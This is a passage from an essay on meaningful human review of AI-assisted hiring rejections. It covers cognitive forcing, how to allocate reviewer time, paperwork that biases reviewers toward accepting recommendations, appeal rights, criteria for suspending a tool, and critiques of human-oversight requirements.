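*Cognitive forcing* means adding a step that makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. Reviewers might have to give a verdict before they see the score, ask to see it, or wait half a minute for it to appear. The EDPS suggests having reviewers make a first decision without the score when the task isn't urgent, partly because the employer can then see how often the score changes their minds.

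The manager should read the advert and the application and record a verdict before seeing the AI's recommendation. The experiments described earlier give this step some support, but people may still abandon a good first judgment once they see what the AI recommends. If the manager's verdict is "interview" and the AI recommends rejection, a second person could decide, or the employer could let the interview go ahead.

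Requiring reviewers to record a first verdict reduces the number of files they can review in a given time. Suppose a manager has 80 hours and spends 24 minutes on each of 200 files. If recording a verdict adds two minutes per file, the manager can review only about 185. If errors are equally common throughout and the manager was catching 70% of them, the catch rate has to rise to about 76% to find as many errors as before. At six minutes a file, the same two minutes would cut the number of files from 800 to 600, and a catch rate of 20% would have to rise to nearly 27%.

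Forcing a first verdict also reduces goodwill, since Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people tend to dislike the most effective forcing steps. A manager who resents the extra step may type "borderline" on every file just to see the score, and the employer would then be paying for the step without getting any independent judgment. One compromise is to force a first verdict only on the files most likely to contain errors, and to show managers the mistakes that this step has caught.

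Airport screeners get this kind of feedback from software called Threat Image Projection. It inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them. Seeded applications could give the same feedback to the payroll manager, who would otherwise seldom hear about a wrong rejection.

### What the reviewer can ask for

The manager should be able to open every attachment, see what data the tool extracted from it, contact the applicant, and have the tool rerun with one fact changed. If the tool gives written reasons, the evidence for each reason should appear beside it.

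Most of these depend on the software company, so the employer has to secure them before it signs the contract. Landau and colleagues recommend that government agencies require contestability in their contracts and stop suppliers from using trade secrecy to block a challenge. A private employer could ask for the same terms, and could also ask the company to keep old versions of the software so that decisions can be rerun. A small employer may have little bargaining power, though.

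The manager also needs someone to run the tests. If an analyst returns results within a day, the employer can hold Owen's letter until then. Few managers will ask for a rerun if each one counts against their daily target.

### How to spend 80 hours on 800 rejections

The EDPS notes that the time a reviewer needs depends on the judgment involved. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving is quicker than deciding whether the driver is breaking the law. Likewise, checking for a certificate takes less time than weighing up a borderline career.

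Suppose the employer has 80 hours to review the 800 recommended rejections, 80 of which are wrong. This example assumes, without measured data, that reviewers catch 20% of errors when they spend six minutes on each case and 70% when they spend 24.

| How the manager spends 80 hours | Errors in the files read | Assumed catch rate | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes on each of the 800 | 80 | 20% | 16 |
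| 24 minutes on a random 200 | about 20 | 70% | 14 |
| 24 minutes on a targeted 200 | 50 (assumed) | 70% | 35 |

Reading a random 200 finds slightly fewer errors than reading everything, but it gives a much better estimate of the total. Fourteen errors at a 70% catch rate suggest about 20 in the sample, or about 80 in the full 800. Allowing for chance in the draw, the total is probably between 45 and 115. An estimate from the six-minute review would be very sensitive to the catch rate. Finding 16 errors would imply a total of 80 if the rate were 20%, but 107 if it were 15%. For either review, the employer needs seeded cases to measure the catch rate.

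Targeting finds the most errors if the employer can guess where they are, and the guess doesn't have to be very good. Reviewing 200 targeted cases finds more errors than the six-minute review if those cases contain at least 23 errors, and 200 random cases would contain about 20. The EDPS similarly recommends checking more of the cases that are high-risk or where the system has low confidence.

The payroll employer could target reviews at scores just below 60 and at files with attachments the tool failed to read. Marta scored 48, so only the second rule would cover her file. The first would cover Owen's, but the manager would not find his deduction in 24 minutes of reading without also ordering a rerun.

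Targeting leaves 30 errors in the other 600 files, which nobody reads. The employer could instead read 150 targeted files and 50 drawn at random from the rest. If the targeting works equally well on the smaller number, this finds about 28 errors instead of 35. Fifty files are too few for a good estimate of the missed errors in one hiring round, but over several rounds they would show whether the targeting was missing a whole class of mistakes.

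Spot checks are not enough under the ICO's draft guidance, so if the employer leaves some rejections unread, it would have to treat them as solely automated and provide the safeguards that apply. It could instead have reviewers spend six minutes on each of the other 600 files. That would take another 60 hours and find about six more errors, or one every ten hours, compared with about one every two hours in the targeted files. Six minutes might also be too short to count as meaningful involvement.

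EDPS also discusses the *four-eyes principle*, under which a second person checks a decision, either after the first person or independently at the same time. If two managers each caught 70% of errors and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 91%. But reading each file twice would limit the 80 hours to 100 files. If those contained 25 errors, the managers would find about 23, while one manager reading 200 files with the same error rate would find 35. In practice, two managers would often miss the same errors, so the second reading is better kept for disputed files.

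These sums leave out the correct rejections that a manager overturns by mistake. The employer should measure those too before choosing a plan.

### Paperwork that favours one answer

A tool used by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, shows how a form can make it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it. *Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases*, or IPIC, recommends which action a caseworker should consider next, and for which migrant. The campaign organisation Privacy International obtained documents about it after a year of freedom of information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

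The Home Office's account appears in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024). The ministry said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptance or rejection. It added that an accepted recommendation takes effect only after a member of staff also enters it in the main casework system. That extra step may offset some of the imbalance. But none of these statements contradicts what Privacy International reported about the explanations, and the regulator was deciding whether the ministry could withhold information about the tool. It did not assess whether caseworkers reviewed cases properly.

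When Privacy International complained to the regulator about the tool, lawyers for some of the people affected said that officials sometimes accepted recommendations without giving reasons. This is consistent with the tool's reported design, but it doesn't establish that officials approved recommendations without proper scrutiny, because an official can examine a case thoroughly and write nothing down.

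If confirming a rejection takes one click and explaining an overrule takes five minutes, overruling nearly doubles the time spent on a six-minute file. This gives a manager in the payroll office who is behind schedule and not quite sure about Marta's blurred scan a reason to click "confirm".

Both regulators' advice could produce the same imbalance. The ICO toolkit tells organisations to log each override and the reasons for it, and the EDPS says reviewers might need to explain why they rejected an output. Those reasons are useful because the employer may learn about the unread scans from them. But the toolkit also asks organisations to log review decisions in general, along with what the reviewer considered, and an employer can apply that to confirmations too.

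For example, the employer could have the manager write on the form, for every decision, which requirement settled it and which page shows whether the applicant meets that requirement. A manager rejecting Marta could not complete the form honestly. For Owen, the manager would have to write that he met every requirement but looked weaker than other applicants, which would at least flag his file for comparison. At 30 seconds a file, this takes under two hours for 200 files and nearly seven for 800. The employer should avoid a drop-down menu, because managers can pick "limited experience" every time without reading anything.

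The employer should hold rejection letters for as long as the manager can reverse an overrule, for example a week. The log should also record the manager's first verdict and the version of the tool, so that the employer can find and reopen the affected cases if a reviewer's judgment or a software update turns out to be faulty.

### Giving applicants a usable appeal

The manager's review uses what the employer knows, and an appeal can add what the applicant knows. Lyons and colleagues list the features of Australian administrative law that help people challenge official decisions. Good practice is to warn people when a decision is likely to go against them and let them respond before it is made. After the decision, they receive notice of it and of how to have it reviewed. They can request a statement of reasons, which should contain the findings on important facts, the evidence for them, and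 the reasons for the decision.

An early warning would probably be enough for Marta. If the employer wrote, "We found no payroll certificate in your three attachments," she could send a clearer copy before anyone rejected her. Owen needs a fuller statement that lists the facts the tool used, including his employment dates, and the factors the employer had ruled out, including gaps. He could then ask whether the gap had counted. Because applicants can't be expected to guess which fact lowered their score, the employer could test every appeal for gaps, names and other likely problems without waiting for a request.

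Landau and colleagues add that the notice should explain what a person must present to contest the decision, and that people must be able to raise relevant facts that the automated process ignored. If a health programme covers "medically necessary" treatment, for instance, people must be able to show necessity using factors that the software doesn't consider. In the payroll case, an applicant might have run a charity's payroll as a volunteer, which the tool does not count as employment.

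Someone other than the manager who confirmed the rejection should hear the appeal and have the power to make a new decision. Lyons and colleagues point out that running the application through the same tool again might only repeat the result. Australian agencies usually review their own decisions first, and an outside body can then review them again. The Cigna patient with the vitamin D test won only at the outside review. Rejected job applicants seldom have an outside body that can reconsider their application, so the employer's own appeal has to be more independent.

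A right to appeal does little if people don't use it. Lyons and colleagues describe Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 245 of whom had chosen not to appeal a platform's decision. Some didn't know how, and others didn't expect a reply. Many who did appeal complained that they got no answer. The employer should put the deadline and a named contact in the rejection letter and answer every appeal. It should also keep a few interview places open until the deadline passes, because otherwise Owen could win his appeal after someone else has taken the job.

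This advice comes from legal practice and expert discussion. Lyons and colleagues compiled their list informally, and Landau's group drew on a workshop about government systems, so neither shows how many wrong rejections such an appeal would correct. Lyons and colleagues also warn that individual appeals may not expose a fault that affects the whole system. If three applicants appeal over unread scans, the employer should check every applicant's scans.

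### Deciding when to stop using the tool

Before it starts using the tool, the employer should decide what would make it suspend use. Once a vacancy is urgent and 800 letters are waiting, the employer will always have a reason to carry on.

The ICO toolkit tells organisations to set an acceptable error rate in advance. It also suggests having a fallback for when reviewers find a problem that casts doubt on the system's competence, and agreeing how long to use the fallback while developers fix the problem. Landau and colleagues call this an "off-ramp". They add that a high rate of challenges may mean an agency should redesign or retire the tool. A low rate is less informative because so few people appeal.

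Suppose the employer will tolerate wrong rejections in 5% of cases. A 24-minute review of 200 random files, with a 70% catch rate, should find about seven wrong rejections. If the true rate were 5%, only about one in a hundred such reviews would find 14 or more, so finding 14 would justify suspending the tool, but finding a single error, such as an unread certificate, would not.

The overall error rate hardly matters if reruns show that the tool deducts points for gaps, which are a forbidden factor. The employer should stop using the scores for everyone with a gap until the developer has corrected the tool, and then reopen the rejections that the deduction may have caused.

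The employer won't use the fallback if it takes too much time. Reading all 1,000 applications by hand for six minutes each would take 100 hours, only 20 more than the employer already spends reviewing rejections.

### When review protects the tool

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, objects to relying on human reviewers at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight, so requiring it can do harm by making faulty tools look safe.

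American authorities have defended controversial tools by pointing to the people who use them. Allegheny County's human services department said that its child welfare score had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff used their own discretion. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing on the understanding that judges would decide how much weight to give them.

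Green also argues that human oversight lets vendors and agencies shift the blame to junior staff. EDPS cites Madeleine Elish's term for such a worker, a "moral crumple zone". The worker takes the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. If Owen's deduction came to light, the software company could say that a manager had confirmed every rejection, and the manager would have to answer for a fault that never appeared on the screen.

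Green proposes requiring an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm for a decision at all, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would review the justification, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. If a tool violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy, adding a reviewer would not make it acceptable.

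One reply is that Green's reading of the evidence is too sweeping. Green acknowledges Allegheny County's hotline staff overrode many faulty scores. Later experiments suggest people can also catch errors when they have a definite standard and a way to check against it, as the manager does with Marta's certificate. The objection is much stronger for hidden faults like Owen's deduction.

Approving a tool in advance would not remove the need for a reviewer either. The tool could pass a thorough public examination in January and fail to read Marta's scan in March, and somebody would still have to notice the failure. An approval process might also give false reassurance if the people running it lacked the time or skill to question a supplier's figures.

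Johann Laux proposes *institutionalised distrust*, which EDPS summarises. Laux would keep human oversight but assume that the overseers may be mistaken, biased or self-interested. Like Green, Laux wants organisations to justify their systems in detail. Laux would also limit or rotate overseers' terms, have several people decide together, keep each body's powers narrow, let people go to court, and test the oversight and publish the results. Laux accepts that this would not guarantee safe systems. EDPS combines the two approaches. It recommends public evaluation and approval alongside human review, and says that organisations should reject some tools outright, such as those said to recognise emotions in recruitment.

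Green's proposal is harder to apply to a private employer, which has no voters to approve its hiring software. But the employer could still write the justification, show it to staff representatives and publish the test results. If its managers caught 70% of unread certificates in seeded cases but almost no hidden deductions, the employer could not claim that manager review protected applicants like Owen. It would have to test whether the tool marks applicants down for career gaps before buying it.
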